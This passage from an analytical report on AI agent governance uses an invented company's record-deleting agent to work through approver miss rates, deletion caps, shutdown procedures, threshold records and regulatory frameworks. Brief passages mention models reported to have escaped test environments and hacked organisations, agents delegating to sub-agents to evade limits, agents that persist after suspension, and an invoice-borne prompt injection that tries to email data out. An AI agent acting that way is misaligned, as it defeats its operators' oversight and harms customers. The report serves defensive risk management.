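| 20% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

An agent that gets one deletion in 1,000 wrong meets the threshold only if approvers miss at most 10% of its errors. If they become careless and miss 20%, the company can expect 0.2 losses a year, twice what it will accept, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

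Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on how people supervise agents. It is an observational study of millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. According to Blockchain News, the share of Claude Code sessions in which users approved every action automatically rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to shift from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in.

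That could be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but it would be a poor way to supervise permanent deletions. The study also can't show whether experience makes people less careful. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have just changed a setting they never liked, and people who trusted the agent from the beginning may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. An interruption also may not mean that the user has caught an error.

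The median turn in the study lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. But the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The company's agent takes about two actions a minute, so it could take more than 80 in 45 minutes. A time limit would stop these few very long runs and rarely affect ordinary work.

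Approval rates don't show how often approvers miss errors. That applies to either figure for Claude Code, the 97% that Anthropic reported or the 93% in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. If the company's agent requests 1,000 deletions a year and one is wrong, a perfect approver approves 999 and an approver who reads nothing approves all 1,000. The managers could not tell the two apart from their approval rates, so they still need to test approvers with planted errors.

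A very strict rule can make the miss rate worse. Suppose the managers require a person to approve all of the agent's million actions a year. At ten seconds each, that takes almost 2,800 hours. With the agent's original login, only about two requests in a million would destroy data, so an approver could go months without seeing one. Reviewing only the 1,000 deletions, at five minutes each, takes 83 hours, and about one in 1,000 is bad. The narrower rule allows 30 times as long for each decision but takes a thirty-third of the total time, and the restricted login covers the other actions. Koch also warns that people will bypass controls that make a system unusable.

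The company can also change what approvers see, so that they don't have to work out what a database command would do. The approval request could give the number of accounts the command would delete and show the latest activity on the most recently active ones. If one of those accounts placed an order last week, the approver has a good chance of noticing that the agent has confused opening dates with closing dates.

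Another option is to have a second AI model check each deletion first. If it misses 40% of bad deletions and people miss 20% of those that remain, 8% get through, and the limit becomes one error in 800. This assumes that the model and the people miss different errors, which may be too optimistic. Koch cites one study in which leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites, and another in which checks at each step reduced harmful tool use under attack by 65% on average. Newer models may do better. Anthropic found that its automatic mode did at least as well as manual review, which suggests that a model can sometimes match people who have stopped paying attention. The managers should still measure the combined miss rate with planted errors before they loosen the limit.

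### What official guidance asks for

The strictest advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out deleting customer records. But the agencies also recommend human approval before an agent deletes critical records, so they seem to expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. They recommend starting with little access and autonomy, expanding them as evaluations allow, and reducing them after failures. The company could follow this by first letting the agent only mark accounts for deletion, then letting it delete them once its marks have proved accurate.

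Several of the guidance's other recommendations would help keep the company's limits in force. A central service should check an agent's permissions at every request, because an agent that was authorised when it started may no longer be. High-impact actions should require credentials issued for that action. Agents should have no write access to their logs, and a person should approve any request to delete one, since reviewers can't find a mistake if the agent has erased the record of it. The guidance also recommends rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. But it gives no figures for these limits and no acceptable miss rate for approvers, so the company has to derive both from its own threshold.

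NIST, NSA and CISA concentrate on what to do when an agent exceeds its limits. They wrote their ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The practices cover five stages:

1. Prepare: build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
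2. Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work and are secure.
3. Respond: preserve and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
4. Recover: verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
5. Report: coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

The preparation includes a written policy that specifies the response to each defined scenario, and software that enforces it automatically. Under the company's policy, for example, the database might revoke the agent's login and alert the head of security if the agent tries to reach the backups. The agencies also recommend running drills and having both people and AI test the controls before anyone relies on them. They recommend using AI for these tests only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

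According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the practices followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others reported that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies want executives to be told about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. They also caution against relying only on AI to monitor other AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. The company's agent produces far less data, so managers can also have people review a sample.

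Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal framework specific to agentic AI at the time of writing. Singapore's framework defines agentic AI by the ability to plan a series of steps towards a set goal, but acknowledges that people disagree about what an agent is. Companies therefore shouldn't wait for an agreed definition before deciding which systems need operating limits. They can start with any system whose access lets it make changes before a person reviews them.

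### When the limits do not hold

A group of agents can exceed the company's risk threshold even if each agent stays within its own limit. Suppose the company runs eight copies of its agent and allows each one 1,000 deletions a year, for a total of 8,000. If the agents get one deletion in 1,000 wrong and approvers miss 5% of the errors, the company can expect 0.4 losses a year, four times its threshold. The approvers also have eight times as many requests to read, so they may miss a larger share of the errors.

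The database should therefore count deletions by all agents together. It also has to reserve each deletion before allowing it. Otherwise, if the count stands at 980, all eight agents could see that 20 deletions remain and each make 20, for a total of 1,140. A shared count also helps when an agent creates other agents to do parts of its job. If each new agent had its own allowance, the first agent could get around its limit by delegating. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators may not always see when an agent creates others.

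Delegation makes suspension harder too. Suppose the agent only marks accounts, and a separate program deletes them 30 days later. On Monday the agent marks 300 accounts by mistake, and on Tuesday the managers suspend it. Unless they also stop the deletion program, it will delete those accounts four weeks later. Agents that the first one created may also keep running under their own logins, and jobs it scheduled may still run. The suspended agent itself might keep acting if a tool has stored an old decision to allow its requests.

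The joint guidance deals with part of this by requiring that delegated permissions expire and that organisations record who granted what to whom. NIST, NSA and CISA add that organisations should map and restrict the ways an agent's activity could persist. The managers can use those records to write a shutdown procedure in which the database first rejects all commands from the agent and anything it created, and staff then cancel scheduled jobs and freeze the list of marked accounts.

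Stopping an agent halfway through a job can itself cause damage. For example, the agent might have deleted an account but not its unpaid invoices. The database can prevent this by treating related changes as a single transaction, so that either all take effect or none do. The managers should rehearse the shutdown on a copy of the database while the agent is busy, and count the changes that still go through after the order to stop. They should then move the copy's clock forward 30 days and count again.

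## Documenting the thresholds and revising them

The company's limits depend on a chain of figures, including the 0.1 losses a year that the managers will accept, the 1,000 deletions the agent may make and the 5% of bad deletions that approvers miss. (All figures about the company are still invented.) A written record would let staff look up the reason for each limit. Suppose there is no record, and the manager who worked out the figures leaves. A year later, a colleague wants the agent to clear a backlog and finds that the database blocks more than 1,000 deletions a year. Nobody remembers why, so she raises the cap to 2,000. If the agent was right at its limit, the company can now expect 0.2 losses a year, although nobody decided to accept more risk.

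### What to write down

A threshold record needs nine entries:

- System and version. The test results belong to one model with one set of supporting software, and the next version may behave differently.
- Autonomy level, with the name of the scale. The same agent can be at level 4 on one scale and level 2 on another.
- Tools and permissions, including what the system must not be able to do. Otherwise a later reader can't tell a deliberate restriction from an oversight.
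- The harm concerned. An agent that rarely destroys data might still leak it, so each harm needs its own limit.
- The limit, with its unit and period. "One in 500" could refer to commands, deletions or whole jobs, and it permits twice the harm if the agent does twice the work.
- Evidence and confidence. Somebody could write "meets the limit" after 1,500 clean tests or after a phone call with the supplier.
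- Who decides. Somebody has to be able to stop the agent without asking the team that relies on it.
- The response if the system crosses the limit. It is easier to agree on this before anyone depends on the agent.
- An expiry date. People miss some changes, so someone should check the system again even if nobody has reported one.

Here is the record for one harm, the permanent loss of records added since the last backup. The limits include the safety margins of two for the assistant and ten for the agent.

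| Entry | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Model 4.1 in a chat window | Model 4.1 with agent software 2.3 |
| Autonomy level (scale from Feng and colleagues) | 1: an engineer runs every command | 4: works alone, but a person approves each deletion |
| Tools and permissions | None; sees the database's structure but no customer records | One login that can't delete or overwrite; another that deletes up to 500 records per command after approval; no access to backups or its own permissions |
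| Harm | Permanent loss of recent records | Permanent loss of recent records |
| Limit | 0.1 losses a year, so 1 bad suggestion in 100,000, for up to 100,000 suggestions a year | 0.1 losses a year, so 1 bad deletion in 5,000, for up to 1,000 deletions a year |
| Evidence and confidence | 300,000 clean tests, enough for 95% confidence | 1,500 clean tests, enough for 95% confidence in 1 in 500 but not 1 in 5,000; approvers caught 150 of 153 planted errors |
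| Who decides | Head of engineering | Head of security |
| Response | Engineers stop using it for commands that delete or overwrite | The database withdraws the right to delete after 3 bad deletions in a month or 5 in a year; any permanent loss or attempt to reach the backups suspends the agent |
| Expiry | 12 months | 1 month |

The model, the harm and the accepted losses are the same for both systems, and nearly everything else differs.

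Filling in the table also exposes two problems. First, the managers put the agent to work after 1,500 clean tests, a tenth of what the limit with its margin requires. At 10p a test, the other 13,500 would cost £1,350. Until they have run them, they could hold the agent to 100 deletions a year, for which 1,500 tests are enough. Second, the managers haven't yet divided the threshold between the two systems, so both records use the full 0.1 losses a year. Giving each system half would double the number of clean tests each needs.

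The one-month expiry comes from Hsu and colleagues, who use it in both their sample records for financial firms. A month is long enough to confirm the model version, try the forbidden commands again and count the bad deletions, but too short to test the approvers properly. The agent requests about 83 deletions a month, so if the managers planted all 153 errors in that time, nearly two-thirds of the requests the approvers saw would be fake, and they would be unusually alert. The managers should spread the planted errors over the year and use the latest 12 months of results at each renewal.

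### When to reopen the record

Some events should reopen the record before it expires.

| Event | What the managers do |
|---|---|
| A new model or new supporting software | Suspend the agent and repeat the tests |
| A new tool or credential | Test what it allows, and set a limit for any new harm |
| Longer runs without review | Test jobs of the new length, and recalculate how much the agent can do before anyone looks |
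| A connection to another agent | Test the agents together, and count their deletions together |
| More work, or new approvers | Recalculate the limit, and plant errors again |
| An incident or near miss | Suspend the agent until they know which entry was wrong |

A near miss can be strong evidence even if it did no damage. The managers had allowed for one misused password every two years. At that rate, the chance of an incident in any given month would be only about 4%, so an attempt in the agent's first month suggests that the true rate is higher.

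Not every change requires a full set of new tests. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a record, changes that call for partial retesting and changes with no effect. If the company redesigned its approval screen, for instance, it would need to retest the approvers but not the model.

The managers also need a way to notice changes. Liu and colleagues tell users of their risk tiers to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or setting change. But their framework's identification fields (type, name, ID number, industry and region) omit the model version, so someone comparing two assessments could not tell from those fields that the supplier had replaced the model. Hsu and colleagues want the list of voiding changes to be machine-readable, so that a new model version suspends the record the same day. The company could have the database compare the agent's permissions with the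 record every night.

### A proposed standard for banks

Hsu and colleagues call their proposed record an Agent Reliability Profile. Their working draft of September 2026 covers most of the company's nine entries and adds the source of each one, which may be a measurement, a check of the system's settings, a signed document or just someone's word. Recording the source is useful because "a person approves each deletion" could come from any of these.

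They also grade the evidence. At level 1, the institution compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running tests. At level 2, the institution tests the agent, and at level 3, an independent assessor does. The institution grades the evidence for the agent's autonomy, setting, permitted actions and controls separately, and the lowest grade becomes the overall level. A bank therefore can't use an outside audit of the agent's permissions to make up for untested approvers.

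The autonomy entry depends on how people supervise the agent in practice. On the autonomy scale, an agent is at T2 if a person approves every material action, so the company's agent would be at T2. If the company found from its logs that approvers were accepting requests without reviewing them, the agent would move to T3, even if its settings hadn't changed.

The sample profiles define scope much more clearly than limits. A coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes, but may not merge or deploy them, alter access controls or read secrets. To pass, it must attempt no catastrophic action "during the run" and must recognise the edge of its remit "above the mandatory threshold". The sample doesn't specify that threshold or the number of runs. Ten runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 26%. A bank adopting the format would still need to add figures like the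 company's.

Filling in profiles by hand would also be slow at a large bank. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at BNY are building agents on its internal platform. They suggest giving such a platform its own profile, with a ceiling on what any agent built on it can do. Individual profiles would refer to the platform's profile. This saves a lot of work, but if an agent exceeds the ceiling, every profile that relies on that ceiling becomes void.

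Nobody yet knows how well the profiles work or which measures best predict real incidents. The first planned trial will test whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.

### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent needs some of these entries from the developer. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 items of public information about each of 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety items (56%), compared with 17% of all items. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to its model. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclosed agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

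A missing entry doesn't prove that the developer did no testing. But Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Their description of HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses configure themselves, shows how this affects a buyer. Breeze chooses the underlying model automatically, so a customer may be unable to record its version or notice when it changes. Actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it, so the autonomy level depends on how the customer sets them up. An outside firm tested Breeze's security, but the public documentation doesn't include the test's methods or results. The customer would have to supply most of the evidence.

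Developers' risk reports can contain much more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each risk report to cover the threats, the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic must also describe any notable departures from the safeguards in its previous report. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

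The limit is the weakest entry in the record. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". These ratings have no unit, so a reader can't tell how much the risk grew or how much further it could grow before the rating changed again. The article also notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the gap shows why someone has to check that the safeguards in a record are actually running.

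### How records fail

Vague terms cause trouble even when everyone is honest. OpenAI and its critics could argue about GPT-5.3-Codex partly because OpenAI had set no measurable level for long-range autonomy. Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for automated research in April 2026 after readers noticed that its wording could mean either doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These differ because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

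The company's record has the same weakness. Under it, the agent loses the right to delete after five "bad deletions" in a year. The managers meant five bad requests, whether or not an approver caught them, but someone could read it as five bad deletions that took effect. If approvers miss 5% of bad requests, the agent would then make about 100 of them before losing that right.

People can also loosen a limit as a system gets close to it. Suppose the agent has made four bad deletions by September, and the team that relies on it proposes raising the number that triggers the rule from five to eight. An agent with twice the permitted error rate would then have a 95% chance of getting through the year without triggering the rule, up from 63%.

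Outsiders often can't tell whether a company relaxed a safety rule for a good reason or just to make it easier to meet. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well have been the right decision, but a company that only wanted an easier deadline could have given the same reason.

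The same review found three other shortfalls, including tests that didn't use some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It may have been right about that too, but it was judging its own compliance.

An outside reviewer can reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR reviewed the August report with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

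Such reviews are valuable but can arrive late. METR published the second one on 5 November, 12 weeks after the report. The company could ask for an outside opinion before it renews the agent's record, while a disagreement could still affect the decision.

### When a revision is credible

The company should revise its thresholds when new evidence shows that the figures behind them are wrong. If a year of planted errors showed that approvers miss 3% of bad deletions instead of 5%, the company should loosen the agent's error limit, and if they missed 12%, it should tighten the limit. In both cases it would still accept 0.1 losses a year.

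Anthropic made a similar case for rewriting its policy in February 2026. It had found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

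The rewrite also weakened some commitments, and people disagreed about whether that was acceptable. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research organisation, argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both views are reasonable, because a revision can be more honest than the old policy and still make people less willing to rely on the next one.

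The company can make its own revisions easier to trust with a few rules:

1. Say whether the change is to an estimate or to the amount of harm the company accepts. New data can justify changing an estimate, but only the board can decide to accept more harm.
2. Keep the old wording, with the date and the reason for the change.
3. Check every system in use against both the old limit and the new one, and record the results.
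4. Have someone who doesn't depend on the system approve any loosening. Anyone responsible for the system can tighten a limit at once.
5. Apply a looser limit only from the next renewal, so that it can't rescue a system that is about to cross the old one.

Anthropic already does some of this. Under its policy, the board approves changes in consultation with the trust that oversees the company, and a public log lists them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target dates of the company's former safety goals. One was to build a better method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards by January 2027, and Anthropic met that goal in October.

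Anthropic's policy does not require it to check its current models against both the old and new versions of a threshold when it revises one. Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold on 8 July, and METR's second review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the revision, so readers know that the definition changed. If the policy also required Anthropic to say whether any model would have crossed the old threshold, readers would know whether the revision made a difference.

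Under the company's rules, the team that wants to raise the agent's limit from five bad deletions to eight would have to show which estimate had changed. The team's being busy in September isn't new evidence about the agent's error rate or its approvers. The head of security should turn the request down, and if the agent makes a fifth bad deletion, the database should revoke the agent's permission to delete.

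## What risk management frameworks would need to change

The company's managers worked out most of their rules themselves, including the yearly limit on data losses and the planted errors that test their approvers. (All figures about the company are still invented.) Another company could follow the best-known AI risk frameworks and still have neither rule, because most of those frameworks treat an agent as one more AI system. Some newer documents cover agents in detail, but they are voluntary.

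### Which frameworks cover agents

NIST's 2023 framework is voluntary and has no separate category for agents. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative specifically for agents, covering industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. This work could help the company identify which agent sent a command to its database, but it doesn't determine how many bad commands the company should accept.

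ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify compliance. The organisation must have criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it chooses those criteria itself. A certificate could therefore show that the organisation has a threshold for its agent without showing that the threshold is adequate.

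The EU's AI Act is binding, but it mostly sorts systems by their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, imposes strict duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring, and requires some other systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI. An assistant that ranks job applicants would be high risk even if a recruiter made every decision. The company's agent probably wouldn't be, although it can delete customers' records. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) notes that the Act doesn't define agentic AI and covers agents under its general definition of an AI system, which allows for "varying levels of autonomy". The rules for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of them to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

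The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. For models that pose systemic risks, the code lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk. But developers must define their risk tiers by a model's capabilities, and other criteria are optional. A model could therefore stay in the same tier whether it is used in an assistant or in an agent that acts without human review.

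California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a binding threshold for autonomous harm. Under this law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
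- carried out a cyberattack, or committed an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Two of the three concern what a model does by itself. But SB 53 specifies only how severe a harm must be. It gives no figure for likelihood, so developers decide how improbable the harm must be. The law also covers only developers of the most advanced models. It would not apply if the company's agent wiped its database.

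Singapore's framework is specific to agents but voluntary. US banking regulators first left agents out but have since produced something similar. In April 2026 they replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk a bank takes by relying on models that may be wrong or misused. The new version, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The exclusion matters less than it might seem because the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to agents. Even so, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general wanted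 Congress to take the opposite approach.

In November the OCC issued its framework for examiners, which does cover agents. Under it, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to set a separate risk appetite for it. Banks may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency they have transferred to it, and how closely people oversee it. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. A training-compute threshold would rank the two in the opposite order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms that this framework isn't enforceable either.

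| Framework | Binding? | Treatment of agents |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | The same as other AI systems |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | No | Standards for security and identity, but no risk thresholds |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | The same as other AI systems |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Duties depend mainly on the use |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but it helps developers show that they comply with the Act | Tool access and oversight count as sources of risk |
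| SB 53 | Yes, for frontier developers | Covers unsupervised attacks, certain crimes and loss of control |
| Singapore's agentic framework | No | Specific to agents |
| SR 26-2 | No | Outside its scope |
| OCC examiner framework | No | Covers agents within existing categories of risk |

The company could comply with every binding rule in the table without calculating how many records its agent may lose.

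### Changes to the four functions

NIST's four functions are a convenient way to organise what is missing. NIST also illustrates the draft of its new framework with these functions, so changes organised under them should still fit.

| Function | What NIST recommends now | What it would have to add for agents | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, clear responsibilities and an inventory of AI systems | An entry for each agent in use, with its owner, its logins and any agents it can create; a person outside the team who can stop it | The board decides how much harm to accept; the head of security keeps the inventory |
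| Map | The system's purpose, tasks and setting, and the organisation's risk tolerance | The worst the agent could do with its permissions, alone and in combination; a yearly limit for each kind of harm | The company using the agent, with facts about the model from its developer |
| Measure | Tests in conditions like those of real use; evidence that the remaining risk is within tolerance | Tests of whole jobs, of every forbidden action and of the approvers; repeat tests when the model or permissions change | The developer tests the model's abilities, the company tests its own agent, and an outsider checks the tests for the most serious harms |
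| Manage | Plans for treating risks, responding to incidents and switching systems off | Limits that software enforces; a shutdown that also stops delegated and scheduled work; agreed steps when another organisation's agent is involved | The company, its suppliers and the other organisation |

Most of the additions fall to the company using the agent, because only that company knows what the agent can reach, such as its customer database. A framework would also need to make the model's developer responsible, because the company can't find out from its own tests whether the model could plan a cyberattack.

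Nobody has yet settled how to divide the work of handling incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. After the meeting, NIST listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. Suppose the company's agent deletes 300 accounts the day after the developer changes the model. The company has the database log, but only the developer knows what changed in the model. Unless the contract requires the developer to share that information, the managers may have to either run an agent they don't understand or stop using it.

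### When nobody can list what the agent will do

The Map function needs the largest change. NIST recommends that organisations define the tasks a system will support, which lets them assess the risks of each one. This works for the agent that deletes old accounts. It is harder to do if the company also gives its staff a general-purpose agent with 20 tools, including email, a web browser and a program that runs code. Staff might ask that agent to book a train one day and to find out why two spreadsheets disagree the next.

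Even if every job took exactly ten steps and each step used one tool, an agent with 20 tools could use them in 20^10 different sequences, or about 10 trillion. An assessor checking one sequence per second would need more than 300,000 years, even without checking what the agent might type into each tool.

Assessors can make a much shorter list of what the agent can affect. Twenty tools form 190 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, an assessor could check them all in about 32 hours and would notice risky combinations, such as reading customer records and sending email. Some dangers require three tools, and checking every set of three would take another 190 hours, which is still possible.

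On a large platform, even the pairs are too numerous to check. Hsu and colleagues report that Stripe, a payments company, connects a single agent service to more than 1,000 skills and tools. That makes about 500,000 pairs, which would take more than 80,000 hours to check. The available tools also vary from one session to the next, so a list of pairs could be out of date before anyone finished checking it.

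The platform ceiling that Hsu and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it applies to classes of action instead of individual tools. The company might use five classes: reading private data, contacting outsiders, spending money, deleting things and changing permissions. These form only ten pairs, however many tools there are. The platform's software must block every class outside the permitted set. The platform also needs a closed list of approved tools and an unalterable record of what each session could do. A single session that got past the ceiling would disprove the claim.

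A ceiling limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't show that the agent does permitted things well. Staff want a general-purpose agent because it can do many things, so a ceiling low enough to be reassuring may make the agent useless. If some employees need it to make payments and others need it to read customer records, a single ceiling for everyone has to allow both.

The company could get around this by approving plans instead of agents. The general-purpose agent would start each job with almost no permissions. Before acting, it would submit a plan listing the data it needed and the changes it would make. Once a person approved the plan, the software would grant the permissions the plan required, for that job only, and block everything else.

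Suppose an employee asks the agent to remind 40 customers about unpaid invoices. The approved plan lets the agent read the invoice table and send one email to each customer's address. If an invoice contains an attacker's hidden instruction to send the whole table to an outside address, the agent may try to obey it, but the email system will block the email because the address isn't in the plan. The assessor didn't have to foresee this attack, or even know that anybody would use the agent for invoices.

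Plan approval wouldn't help if the agent confused paid invoices with unpaid ones. The approver would approve a sensible plan, and 40 customers who had already paid would get a reminder. Plans can also be too vague to enforce ("fix the customer's problem"), and an agent often has to change its plan after seeing the result of a step. If it needed approval for every change, the company would be back to approving single actions.

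Review time depends on which plans need a person's approval. If staff gave the agent 50,000 jobs a year and each plan took three minutes to review, reviewing every plan would take 2,500 hours, and approvers would probably stop reading carefully. If only the 4% of plans with hard-to-undo changes went to a person, review would take 100 hours. Software could approve the rest by checking them against the ceiling.

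The Map function would need two levels of assessment. The company would assess the agent's maximum risk once, before anyone used it, and assess the riskier jobs as they came up. Conventional assessment happens almost entirely before deployment, which is cheaper but works only if people know what the system is for.

### Agents from different organisations

An approved plan controls only the company's own agent. Suppose the company's purchasing agent buys laptops from a supplier's sales agent. The purchasing agent cancels and reorders whenever the price falls, and the sales agent cuts the price slightly whenever a customer cancels. Each follows a reasonable rule, but together they could produce 3,000 cancelled orders overnight. Neither company would find this problem by testing only its own agent.

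*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies these systems by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

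| Situation | Example | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Its purchasing agent and its accounts agent | Test them together, and stop both |
| Federated | Its purchasing agent and a supplier's agent in a marketplace | Limit its own agent, and rely on the marketplace's rules for the other |
| Open | Its purchasing agent and an unknown seller's agent on the internet | Restrict its own agent to narrow tasks, or depend on whatever public safeguards exist |

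The company could cap its own agent at ten cancellations a day, which would stop the overnight loop in all three situations. It couldn't make the supplier disclose which model its agent uses or switch that agent off. A marketplace operator could require both, and could suspend an agent that misbehaved. On the open internet, there may be no one who can impose these requirements.

Reid and colleagues mainly argue that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on the situation. This is a problem for all four functions, because NIST wrote them for an organisation managing its own systems. The company can "manage" the risk from a stranger's agent only by limiting its own exposure. Reid and colleagues identify gaps that no existing organisation can close, but they deliberately make no policy recommendations. They also chose their examples selectively, so their report is more useful for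 working out who could act than for estimating how often these failures occur.

The company's risk threshold of 0.1 losses a year should therefore include losses that other people's agents cause through its systems, because its customers won't care whose agent deleted their records. If the managers can't estimate that part of the risk, they can deny outside agents access to any login that allows deletion.

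### Extending the frameworks or replacing them

Regulators could add these requirements to existing frameworks or create new ones. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. The OCC's framework takes a similar approach by adding considerations about agents to established areas such as cybersecurity and compliance.

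Nagaraj and Lee work through the case for extension in the most detail. They take the steps banks already use to manage model risk and adapt them to agents. A bank would still keep an inventory of its systems, sort them into tiers, have independent people challenge the evidence, and monitor the systems in use. The limits on each kind of harm would serve as the bank's risk appetite statement.

A bank can hold capital to absorb losses from bad loans, but Nagaraj and Lee find that this step has no equivalent for agents. Money set aside for a data leak can pay compensation, but it can't make the data private again. Instead of calculating capital, they calculate containment, meaning how much prevention, review and reversibility an agent needs.

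They also find a risk that no bank can remove by managing its own agents well. If many banks build agents on the same model, one fault can affect all of those agents at once, and adding more agents doesn't reduce the risk. Each bank bears only part of the damage its agents could cause to others, so it has too little reason to pay for prevention. They propose limiting how much the financial system depends on any single model, which regulators would have to do.

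Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and think the problems are more fundamental than missing steps. They call NIST's framework "structurally inadequate" for agents because of how it treats autonomy and testing, and they criticise the EU AI Act for how it divides responsibility.

They argue that autonomy isn't a sliding scale, because a system either runs in a loop or it doesn't. They are right that this difference matters more than how advanced the model is. An old model in a loop with permission to change a database can do more damage than the best model that only writes text. But human approval also matters. If approvers catch 95% of the bad deletions that the company's agent proposes, they reduce those losses by a factor of 20, even though the agent still runs in the same loop. The Map row should record both whether the system acts in a loop and how often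 a person can stop it.

They also argue that conventional testing, which compares a fixed output with a known answer, can't validate a system that chooses its own steps. That claim is too strong for agents with a definite job. The managers could judge the agent's 1,500 test deletions by the final state of the database, without knowing in advance which commands it would run. The criticism is much harder to answer for the general-purpose agent, because nobody has a representative sample of its future jobs or a correct answer for most of them.

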